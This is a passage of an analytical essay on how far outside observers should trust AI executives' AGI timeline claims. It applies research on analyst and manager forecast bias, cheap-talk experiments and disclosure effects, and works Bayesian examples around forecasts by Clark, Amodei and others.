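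Small traders may not have known which analysts were affiliated, but Malmendier and Shanthikumar argue that this can't be the whole explanation, since anyone could see that analysts almost never said "sell". Small traders also paid no special attention to the least slanted advice, which came from brokerages that never sell shares or bonds for companies. Trade size is only a rough guide to who is trading, which weakens the evidence. Large traders may also have discounted the advice because of their own research, without considering the analysts' motives.

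In these results, some listeners correct for a speaker's incentives and some don't, so the public can't be assumed to correct automatically for those of executives. This matches the model in which part of the audience is credulous, which gives the speaker a reason to exaggerate.

Competition between analysts didn't remove the bias either. Affiliated analysts slanted their advice more when more analysts covered the same company. So competition between AI companies doesn't necessarily make them publish honest timelines.

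Slanted advice can still be useful. Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite research by Jegadeesh and colleagues which found that changes in an analyst's recommendation, rather than its level, are informative. This supports comparing Demis Hassabis's predicted dates with his earlier ones, at least while his slant stays the same.

### Speaking in two tongues

Analysts who are too positive may be slanting their advice, or they may sincerely like the companies they cover. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2014) distinguishes these explanations by comparing analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts. A sincerely over-optimistic analyst should be too positive in both. An analyst who wants to attract small investors and please the company's managers would instead give a high recommendation, which small investors follow, and a modest earnings forecast,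 which the managers can then beat.

They found that this second pattern was common, especially among analysts with stronger conflicts of interest, so at least some of the slant was deliberate. In *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, Li and Xing (2019) found that analysts who do this make less accurate forecasts but are more likely to stay at the same firm or avoid a demotion, apparently because their employers value something else more than accuracy.

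A listener could in principle run the same test on an AI executive, given two statements about the same event made at about the same time. A sincerely over-optimistic executive should give early dates even where they don't help him, while one who is slanting his forecasts should give early dates to investors and later ones wherever an early date would hurt him. Anthropic's prospectus can't serve as the second statement because it leaves out Amodei's dates.

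### Managers forecasting their own earnings

Company managers resemble AI executives more closely than analysts do, because managers forecast their own companies' results and know things that outsiders don't. In *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, Rogers and Stocken (2002) collected 955 annual earnings forecasts that 600 American companies made between 1996 and 2000. On average, managers made these forecasts about six months before the financial year ended.

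Rogers and Stocken expected managers to slant their forecasts more when the slant was hard to detect. A forecast that is far too high looks like an honest mistake if the company's earnings vary widely from year to year, but suspicious if they barely change. Rogers and Stocken therefore scored each company on how hard its earnings were to predict, using signs such as how much analysts disagreed and how wide the manager's forecast range was.

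Managers slanted their forecasts in whichever direction suited them when earnings were hard to predict and they were least likely to get caught. Among these companies, those in financial trouble made more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones, presumably because their managers wanted to keep their jobs. Companies in industries dominated by a few firms made more pessimistic forecasts than companies elsewhere, which fits a wish to make the industry look unattractive to newcomers. The published version, Rogers and Stocken (2005), also considers the incentives created by the threat of lawsuits and by managers' trading in their own companies' shares, and reaches a similar conclusion.

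The arrival of AGI is very hard to predict, so this finding suggests that AI executives have plenty of room to slant their forecasts. Rogers and Stocken also found that forecasts made further ahead were more optimistic, and AGI forecasts cover years instead of months. But incentives shouldn't get the blame for every wrong date. Their full model, which included several factors besides incentives, explained only about 27% of the variation in managers' errors.

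They left out the need to raise money, an incentive that matters a great deal for AI companies, because earlier research had found that managers about to raise money made unbiased forecasts. That research attributed the lack of bias to the severe threat of a lawsuit. But *Should Managers Provide Forecasts of Earnings?* (Miller 2009), a review of the research, reports that managers seem to issue more good-news forecasts when they are selling their own shares in an offering, as Anthropic's founders did in November. Both findings are about earnings forecasts, though, and a shareholder would find it much harder to sue over a prediction made at Davos about software engineers.

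### Bad news that wasn't bad enough

Listeners tend to trust a speaker who says something against his own interest. The models mostly justify that trust, but the evidence from managers supports it less.

Rogers and Stocken called a forecast good news if it was at or above the analysts' average and bad news if it was below. Share prices rose less after good news if the company's situation suggested that its managers were being too optimistic, so investors seemed to be correcting for slant. They did not correct for it after bad news. When a bad-news forecast was predictably too optimistic, the company's shares tended to fall further over the next 30 trading days, perhaps because investors were slow to recognise the slant.

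The bad-news forecasts were no more accurate than the good-news ones. Managers who forecast bad news still understated how bad it was, and their earnings forecasts were too high by an average of about 1.8% of the share price. Good-news forecasts were too high by about 1.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant. For a $50 share, these errors are about 90 cents and 75 cents of earnings per share.

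An AI executive who moves his date from 2027 to 2029 may be doing the same thing. The listener has good reason to believe that progress has disappointed him, but 2029 may still be biased, even if he disliked announcing it.

A later study by the accounting researcher Hurwitz found, by contrast, that investors tended to find bad-news forecasts less credible than good-news ones, according to Kiplinger's *Bad News on Earnings?*. Accounting Today's *Study finds investors distrust negative forecasts* reports that the risk of being sued made companies' good-news forecasts less optimistic but had no effect on their bad-news forecasts. Neither this study nor the earlier one suggests that investors should take bad news at face value.

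Investors can also be too sceptical. Ng, Tuna and Verdi (2014), in *Management forecast credibility and underreaction to news*, found that share prices initially react too little to managers' forecasts. So the finding that small investors trusted analysts too much doesn't generalise to every audience and every interested forecaster. Someone who has read a lot about AI hype may already discount executives' dates too much.

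### Soft talk and checkable statements

Managers often add statements to an earnings forecast to make it more convincing. *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts* (Hutton, Miller and Skinner, 2003) divides these into "soft talk", such as general remarks about how well things are going, and statements about the future that investors could later check. Miller's review gives forecasts of revenue and expenses as examples of checkable statements.

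Good-news forecasts moved share prices only when managers added checkable statements, while bad-news forecasts moved prices with or without them. Managers were about as likely to add soft talk to good news as to bad, but they were more likely to add checkable statements to good news, as if they knew that investors would otherwise ignore it.

This is some of the best evidence for the strict view that only checkable statements deserve weight. But managers chose when to add the details, and those with the strongest results may have been the most willing to add them. The price reactions also show only what investors believed, not whether they were right.

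An AI executive's equivalent of a revenue forecast would be a list of milestones he expects on the way to AGI. He might say that powerful AI will arrive in 2028, and that by the middle of 2027 his company's models will complete week-long research tasks without help. If they couldn't, listeners would know a year early that something was wrong with the forecast.

Miller finds that investors also respond more when a forecast is precise, short-term, or from a company whose past forecasts were accurate. Companies with a very good record can move their share price even with an extreme forecast. AI executives' claims about AGI have none of these advantages, so investors would respond weakly if they treated the claims like earnings forecasts.

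Even a good record can be misleading, because forecasters can sometimes make their own predictions come true. Miller describes research by Kasznik which found that managers adjust their accounts to meet their earnings forecasts, though auditors limit how far they can go. Nobody audited OpenAI's announcement that it had built its research intern on time, so OpenAI had more freedom than a manager to decide that it had met its own target.

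### Senders who lie too little

Economists can only guess what an analyst or a manager in the market really knew, but in a laboratory they can control what a subject knows. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang tested Crawford and Sobel's model in the laboratory in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006). The sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a number and earned more the closer it was to the true one. The sender earned most when the receiver's choice was too high by a fixed amount, called the sender's bias.

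When the bias was 4, a sender who saw a 1 wanted the receiver to choose 5. In theory, messages carry no information when the bias is this large, so receivers should have ignored them. But the messages were more informative than the theory predicts, and receivers relied on them more than they should have. A larger bias still made the messages less informative, as expected in theory.

One explanation is that people think only a step or two ahead. Suppose a sender assumes that the receiver will believe him, so he adds 4 to the number he sees, stopping at 9. He says 5 when the number is 1, 7 when it is 3, and 9 for anything higher. A receiver who understood this could work out that 5 means 1 and 7 means 3. The sender's lies are informative because he hasn't considered that she might see through them. But a receiver who believes every message will choose 5 when the number is 1, as he hoped.

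People also seem to dislike lying. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019). In a typical experiment, people rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. Across all the experiments, participants gave up on average about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

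These experiments are evidence against the view that executives' claims contain no information, because speakers were more honest than the theory predicts even when honesty cost them money. In a 2020 survey of experiments on strategic communication, Andreas Blume, Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim also describe such overcommunication as a common finding. But most participants were students playing for small sums. AI executives have far more to gain, and they have lawyers and communications staff who can think several steps ahead. The experiments also dealt with facts that the sender knew for certain, whereas nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

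### Listeners who forgive silence

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether listeners treat silence as bad news in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their experiment, one player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The other, the receiver, tried to guess the number, and the sender earned more when the guess was higher. By the unravelling argument, senders should reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should treat silence as a 1.

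Senders revealed high numbers and hid low ones, but they hid more than the theory predicts. They could do this because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing, and the senders had judged the receivers quite accurately. For example, if receivers respond to silence by guessing 2.2, senders with a 1 or a 2 will stay silent. If those two numbers are equally common, the average hidden number is 1.5, so receivers guess too high by 0.7 on average.

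Cinema audiences make a similar mistake. Film studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, usually because it isn't very good. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found that these films earned roughly 10 to 30% more than their quality would predict, so some people hadn't inferred from the lack of reviews that the film was probably bad.

Receivers in the experiment became more sceptical when they learned the hidden number after every round. Outsiders who follow AI rarely get this kind of feedback. If a company doesn't publish how much its unreleased model speeds up research, they may never learn the result, or whether there was one. The experiment suggests that they will assume too good a result when a company stays silent. But senders in the experiment always knew the number and lost nothing by revealing it, while an AI company may not have run the test or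 may be protecting a secret. It is therefore reasonable to judge a silent AI company somewhat less harshly than receivers should have judged a silent sender.

### When everyone knows about the conflict

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, found that telling listeners about a conflict of interest can hurt them. In the experiment, one person had to estimate the value of a jar of coins after a brief look from a distance. An adviser who had seen the jar up close suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

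| What the adviser earned more for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.50 | $14.20 |
| A high estimate, which the estimator didn't know | $20.20 | $16.80 |
| A high estimate, which the estimator did know | $24.20 | $18.10 |

Once estimators knew about the conflict, they took about $6 off the advice instead of a little over $3. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, more than the extra discount. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more because they expected to be discounted, and that they may also have felt exaggerating was fair now that the estimator had been warned.

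Listeners already know that AI executives have a conflict of interest. The audience at Davos knew without being told that Amodei ran a company that was raising money. A listener who discounts his claims because he has shares to sell may still discount them too little, like the estimators in the bottom row.

The result doesn't show that disclosure always backfires, because the advisers were strangers who had no reputation to protect and couldn't get rid of their conflict. In a 2014 paper, *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and more of them avoided it when they had to disclose it. An AI executive can't easily avoid a conflict of interest, but a company could have someone without shares publish its forecasts.

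### One event instead of quarterly results

AI executives differ most from the people in these studies in how rarely anyone can check their forecasts. A company manager forecasts this year's earnings, publishes an audited figure a few months later, and does the same the next year. Economists could measure the bias in analysts' and managers' forecasts because they could compare them with hundreds or thousands of results.

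Suppose an AI executive deliberately names dates two years too early, and his honest errors are typically four years in either direction. A listener couldn't distinguish his slant from honest error after one forecast. If the honest errors are independent, averaging n forecasts reduces them to 4/√n years. The listener therefore needs 16 forecasts to reduce them to one year, which is small enough for a two-year slant to stand out. A manager who forecasts every quarter provides that many in four years.

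Forecasts of AGI can't provide independent errors, because they all depend on the same event. If AGI arrives in 2035, everyone who said 2028 will have been seven years too early, perhaps because of one technical obstacle that nobody foresaw. This problem remains whether a listener collects 16 dates from one executive or one date from each of 16 executives. She would learn much more from forecasts of different things that can be checked sooner, such as test results, revenue or how much of a company's code its AI writes.

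Managers seem willing to make forecasts that others can check when they can influence the outcome. *Management Earnings Forecasts and Other Forward-Looking Statements* concludes that managers care more about whether they can control an outcome than about the risk that others will check it. An AI company has some control over what its models can do in six months, but much less over when the world will have AGI.

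Miller recommends that managers publish forecasts for several periods at once, with more precision for the nearer ones, and explain their errors afterwards. He admits that nobody had tested this as a complete policy. But if an AI company followed it, a listener could start to measure the company's slant long before anyone knew whether its AGI forecasts were right.

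## How far a timeline claim should move an outside observer

If an executive has seen no evidence that an outside observer hasn't, his timeline claim is only another opinion about evidence she already has, even if he is honest. So before she decides how far to change her own estimate, she has to ask what he has seen and how much it reveals about the date.

### What executives see first

The best argument for deferring to executives is that they see the evidence earlier. They use the next model before outsiders can, and they know which experiments failed and how much they will spend on the model after that. The careers charity 80,000 Hours adds, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, that company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even though they have been too optimistic.

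Events in spring 2026 support this argument. On 20 April, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) to predict the longest software task, as measured by METR, that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Anthropic had been using that model internally since 24 February, according to the forecasters at AI Futures Project, so its staff presumably had a good idea in April that the model had almost reached the level the median expert predicted for December.

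Outsiders can't always catch up by waiting for a public release. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists three models, including Mythos, that companies gave only to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research warned that restricting access in this way could also delay any public check of Anthropic's forecast about powerful AI.

Executives see new models before the public does, but their head start seems fairly short. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, six weeks after it began using the model. If task length doubles every four months, a six-week lead gives insiders models that can handle tasks about 27% longer than the best public models can. Seeing six weeks further along the same trend doesn't change the date at which it reaches AGI. The lead would matter more if AI sped up research. If task length doubled every two months,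 for example, the same six weeks would put insiders 61% ahead.

An executive's private information is most useful when it shows that the trend has changed speed. If AI needs eight more doublings to reach some milestone, that takes 44 months at 5.5 months per doubling, but only 32 months at four. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four in early 2026. But he based the change on METR's published results, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), so he didn't need a company's private information to make it.

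Outsiders can also soon test many of the capabilities themselves. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

Some inside information reaches outsiders even when they can't test the models. Anthropic's employees reported that a September 2025 model made them 1.25 times as fast at coding, and that Mythos, seven months later, made them four times as fast. AI Futures Project thinks they probably exaggerate, but it tracks the gain, meaning the speedup above 1, which rose from 0.25 to 3. If employees always reported twice the true gain, the true gain would still have grown twelvefold. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure is a median for 30 of the heaviest users and the second is a kind of average.

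Kokotajlo uses these surveys cautiously. He assumes that AI currently makes coders twice as fast and that the gain, meaning the speedup minus one, doubles every five months. He guesses that once AI makes coders 20 times as fast, a company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives spring 2028. The survey figures, once corrected for Mythos being unusually good, suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would give late 2027.

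### Building AI and forecasting it

People who build AI aren't necessarily good at predicting it. 80,000 Hours points out that a researcher can publish papers on one type of algorithm without knowing much about trends across the field. In a large 2022 survey, AI researchers expected that AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python code until around 2027. A year later, they said 2025, though AI could perhaps already do it when they answered.

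The researchers' answers in 2023 were also inconsistent. They gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047, but only a 20% chance that it could automate every occupation by 2079. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see how both could be right.

Professional forecasters make mistakes too. The superforecasters in a 2022 survey made predictions about computing power that had already proved wrong by the time 80,000 Hours reviewed them. Neither group has a good enough record for an observer to adopt its dates without adjustment.

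AI Futures Project gives insiders' opinions a little weight. Some company researchers it respects expect AI research to be automated sooner than the project does, and they say so in private, where they have less to gain from hype, as well as in public. They may still be over-optimistic. The project also reasons that if nobody at the AI companies had expected automated coding by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be slight evidence for it. But many other researchers have longer timelines.

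FutureSearch notes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and those who do don't generally update them. If executives did both, observers could learn more from them.

### Executives' dates and outsiders' dates

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The gap remained in 2026, but much of it depends on how the terms are defined.

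The closest comparison between an executive's forecast and an outsider's is on AI that builds AI. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, put the chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. A month earlier, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research by the same date at a bit below 30%, nearly double his previous 15%. He had earlier put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

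| Forecaster, 2026 | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, February | a "country of geniuses in a data center" | about 50% within one to three years |
| Clark, May | a frontier model can train its successor without human help | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| Hassabis, October | AI has the full range of human cognition | two to three years |
| Greenblatt, April | full automation of AI research and development | a bit below 30% by the end of 2028 |
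| Kokotajlo, April | an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | median of mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project, April | the same | median of mid-2030 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, February | a four-part test that includes robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April to May | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% or more of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost | median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
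| Its superforecasters, April to May | the same | median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives at all, and they see only an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree by 2100 that it exists. Their date for an overall 50% chance is therefore later. It is the year by which they think AGI is 62.5% likely, assuming it arrives, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. On that assumption they gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the year is around 2057.

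AI Futures Project is forecasting something much narrower, since a company could stop needing human programmers while AI was still bad at legal work. In August, it also said that its dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. 80,000 Hours says the Metaculus test is too hard because it requires robotics, which lags behind, and too easy because an AI could pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

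Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement between forecasts. Hassabis and the experts describe fairly similar systems, but their dates are about 20 years apart. Clark and Greenblatt describe systems that are even more alike, yet Clark's probability is about twice Greenblatt's.

### One executive says "soon"

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. She thinks half of executives are candid, and the other half promote their companies by saying "soon" whatever the facts are. The candid ones can be wrong, and they say "soon" 80% of the time if AGI is near and 20% of the time if it is far off.

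If AGI is near, the chance that a randomly chosen executive says "soon" is half of 80% plus half of 100%, or 90%. If it is far off, the chance is half of 20% plus half of 100%, or 60%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, as in one of the Davos examples, and the observer's belief rises from 20% to about 27%.

If he says "not soon", which only a candid executive ever does, the ratio is 0.25 and her belief falls to about 6%.

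More generally, let c be the share of executives who are candid, and let p and q be the chances that a candid one says "soon" if AGI is near and if it is far off. Then the likelihood ratio of "soon" is:

(cp + 1 − c) / (cq + 1 − c)

This table varies the inputs. All of them are illustrative, and nobody has estimated the real ones.

| Belief beforehand | Share who are candid | Candid executives say "soon" if near / if far | Belief after "soon" | Belief after "not soon" |
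|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | – | 20% | – |
| 20% | 10% | 80% / 20% | 21% | 6% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% / 20% | 27% | 6% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% / 20% | 37% | 6% |
| 20% | 100% | 80% / 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% / 40% | 22% | 14% |
| 20% | 50% | 95% / 5% | 32% | 1% |
| 5% | 50% | 80% / 20% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% / 20% | 60% | 20% |

Promoters limit how much an observer can learn from "soon". Even if candid executives were never wrong, the likelihood ratio would be 1/(1 − c), where c is the share of executives who are candid. If half are promoters, the ratio is 2, and her belief would rise to only 33%. So when she distrusts half the speakers, learning how good the candid executives' evidence is would change her belief much less than learning whether this executive is candid.

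The observer has to guess what share of executives are candid. She should be wary of guessing too high, because people in experiments often discounted biased advice too little even when they knew about the bias.

### When a second executive agrees

If a second executive also says "soon" and is independent of the first, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 again, and her belief rises to about 36%. If he only repeats what the first one said, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 27%.

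Most pairs of executives are somewhere in between. They may share evidence, such as the same published test results. They may also share incentives, for example because both are raising money from the same investors. These have quite different effects, as one can see by working out the extreme cases:

| What the executives share | Belief after two say "soon" | Belief after ten say "soon" |
|---|---|---|
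| Nothing | 36% | 94% |
| The same evidence, but each is candid or not independently | 35% | 50% |
| The same incentives (all are candid or none are), but each has his own evidence | 28% | 22% |
| Both | 27% | 27% |

When executives have only their evidence in common, a second "soon" makes it more likely that at least one of them is reporting that evidence honestly. After ten such claims, the observer can be almost certain of this, so her estimate ends up at 50%, the same as it would be after hearing from a single candid executive.

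If ten executives share the same incentives but have independent evidence, their agreement should persuade an outside observer less than a single executive's claim would. Ten candid people, each with their own imperfect evidence, would rarely all agree, even if AGI were near. If all ten say "soon", the most likely explanation is that they are all promoters.

Clark and Amodei co-founded the same company. They both own shares in it and see the same internal results, so Clark's agreement with Amodei adds little evidence. Hassabis works at a different company and sees different models, so his agreement is stronger evidence. It is still not fully independent, because he reads the same papers and has presumably talked to many of the same people.

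Outside forecasters aren't fully independent of the companies or of each other. The AI Futures Project uses Anthropic's staff surveys, and Kokotajlo partly defers to Greenblatt and Lifland. Clark cites Ajeya Cotra's forecast that AI might do 100-hour tasks by the end of 2026. If all these people agree on a date, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently.

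In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. When both are biased in the same direction, she does no better than if she consulted only the less biased one. When they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both is always better, and letting them argue back and forth can bring out the whole truth.

Both experts in that model know the truth, so the second can't add any facts. A second AI executive can, so he may still be worth hearing. But the advice to look for opposite biases applies to AI too. Suppose a well-known sceptic would be embarrassed if AGI came early. He has a 50% chance of always saying "not soon" and a 50% chance of being as candid and well informed as a candid executive. If the executive says "soon" and the sceptic says "not soon", the two statements cancel out exactly, and the listener's probability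 that AGI will come soon stays at 20%. If both say "soon", it rises to 60%.

A listener's own evidence also helps her decide whom to believe. In Hörner and Onuchic's basic model, one speaker is an expert and the other is a quack. If the possible dates run from 2027 to 2042 and the listener's evidence can be off by up to seven and a half years, she picks the expert 67% of the time. If her evidence is never off by more than a year and a half, that rises to 91%. So someone who follows the benchmarks herself learns more from executives' claims, provided she doesn't count the benchmarks twice.

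### Evidence she has already counted

Clark writes that his reasoning comes "primarily from public information". He cites SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, on which the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. He also cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of research papers. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. He also relies heavily on METR's measurements of task length.

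Suppose a listener starts at 20%, reads about these results herself and decides that they are twice as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. Her belief rises to 33%. Then she reads Clark's essay. If she multiplies her odds by 1.5, she gets to 43%. But if Clark based his view only on the same results, then given those results he would have written the same essay whether or not AGI was near. The essay's likelihood ratio is then 1, and she should stay at 33%.

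With E standing for the evidence she has already counted, the ratio she needs is:

P(claim | near, E) / P(claim | far, E)

This ratio is usually closer to 1 than the ratio for someone who has seen no evidence. It probably isn't exactly 1 for Clark, because he can see how Anthropic's unreleased models are doing and might not have written 60% if they had been disappointing.

AI Futures Project also relies on METR's measurements. A reader who changes her estimate after seeing METR's chart, then Kokotajlo's date, then Clark's essay may be counting one chart three times. The project was encouraged that forecasts based on task length, coding speedups and company revenue gave similar dates for automated coding. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

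News coverage makes it even easier to count the same forecast twice. Clark's 60% also appeared in The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* and in an interview with Axios, but someone who read all three has still heard only one forecast.

### Clark's 60%

A listener who hears a timeline claim can work through it in this order:

1. Decide exactly what has to happen, and by when.
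2. Ask what the speaker would have said if the event were far off.
3. Check whether the claim cost him anything and which parts of it she can verify.
4. Multiply her odds by a likelihood ratio for whatever she hadn't already counted.

The first step is hard for Clark's estimate because he describes the AI in different ways. At the start of the essay, it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". At the end, it is a frontier model that "is able to" train its successor. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he says people would be able to tell an AI to make a better version of itself, and it would do so completely autonomously. An AI that follows a known recipe to train a slightly better model might meet all of these descriptions without being able to replace Anthropic's researchers. Greenblatt's "full automation" sounds harder to achieve, which may explain part of the gap between their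 numbers.

Clark's forecast is about what an AI will be able to do. Anthropic has told investors that it doesn't currently expect to be able to allow this safely without human oversight, so a model might gain the ability without anyone outside the company seeing it used. If a listener counts only a public demonstration that outside evaluators confirm, she is asking about a less likely event than the one Clark gave 60%.

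On the second step, Clark had reasons to say something like this anyway. He runs the Anthropic Institute, which published a research agenda about self-improving AI in the same week, and Axios called the agenda "a positioning play". He says he reached his view reluctantly, but someone promoting the agenda could also say that.

Some of the essay is harder to explain as promotion. Clark doesn't expect the event in 2026, and he gives only 30% for 2027. He reports that AI systems get about half the improvement human researchers do when fine-tuning small models. He also thinks AI hasn't yet shown the creativity that research sometimes needs. He says nothing more impressive has replaced Move 37, a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo ten years earlier, and he takes this as a weak sign against his view.

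Clark risked little by making the estimate. A listener can check most of the benchmark scores, but not the step from those scores to 60%, and if the event doesn't happen, Clark can say that he gave that a 40% chance. He did at least commit himself to the view that if it doesn't, the current approach to AI has some fundamental deficiency and needs new human ideas.

Finally, suppose the listener starts at 30%, close to Greenblatt's figure, which already takes most of the public evidence into account. She still thinks there is a 50% chance that Clark is candid. Since she has already counted the benchmarks, she thinks only his private information could add anything. She guesses that a candid Clark would publish a figure this high 60% of the time if the event is coming by the end of 2028 and 40% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and her belief rises to about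 33%.

If she used 1.5 because she forgot that she had already counted the benchmarks, she would get 39%. She would also get 39% if she were certain that Clark was candid. Neither result is close to 60%.

Her starting point matters much more than Clark's essay. The institute's experts give AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, and although AGI is a harder test than Clark's, a second listener who shares their outlook might start at 5%. The same essay would move that listener to about 6%. The two could agree completely about Clark's honesty and still be 27 points apart, so they would learn more by arguing about the benchmarks than about his motives.

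If a candid Clark had published a lower figure instead, it should have moved the first listener further, from 30% down to about 22%.

Clark's figures also allow a check before the end of 2028. He gives the event a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028, so 30 of the remaining 70 points fall in 2028. If it hasn't happened by January 2028 and nothing else has changed his mind, he should then give it about a 43% chance of happening that year. If he still says 60%, the listener should ask what new evidence he has seen. If he can't point to any, she should suspect that he is just moving the date back.
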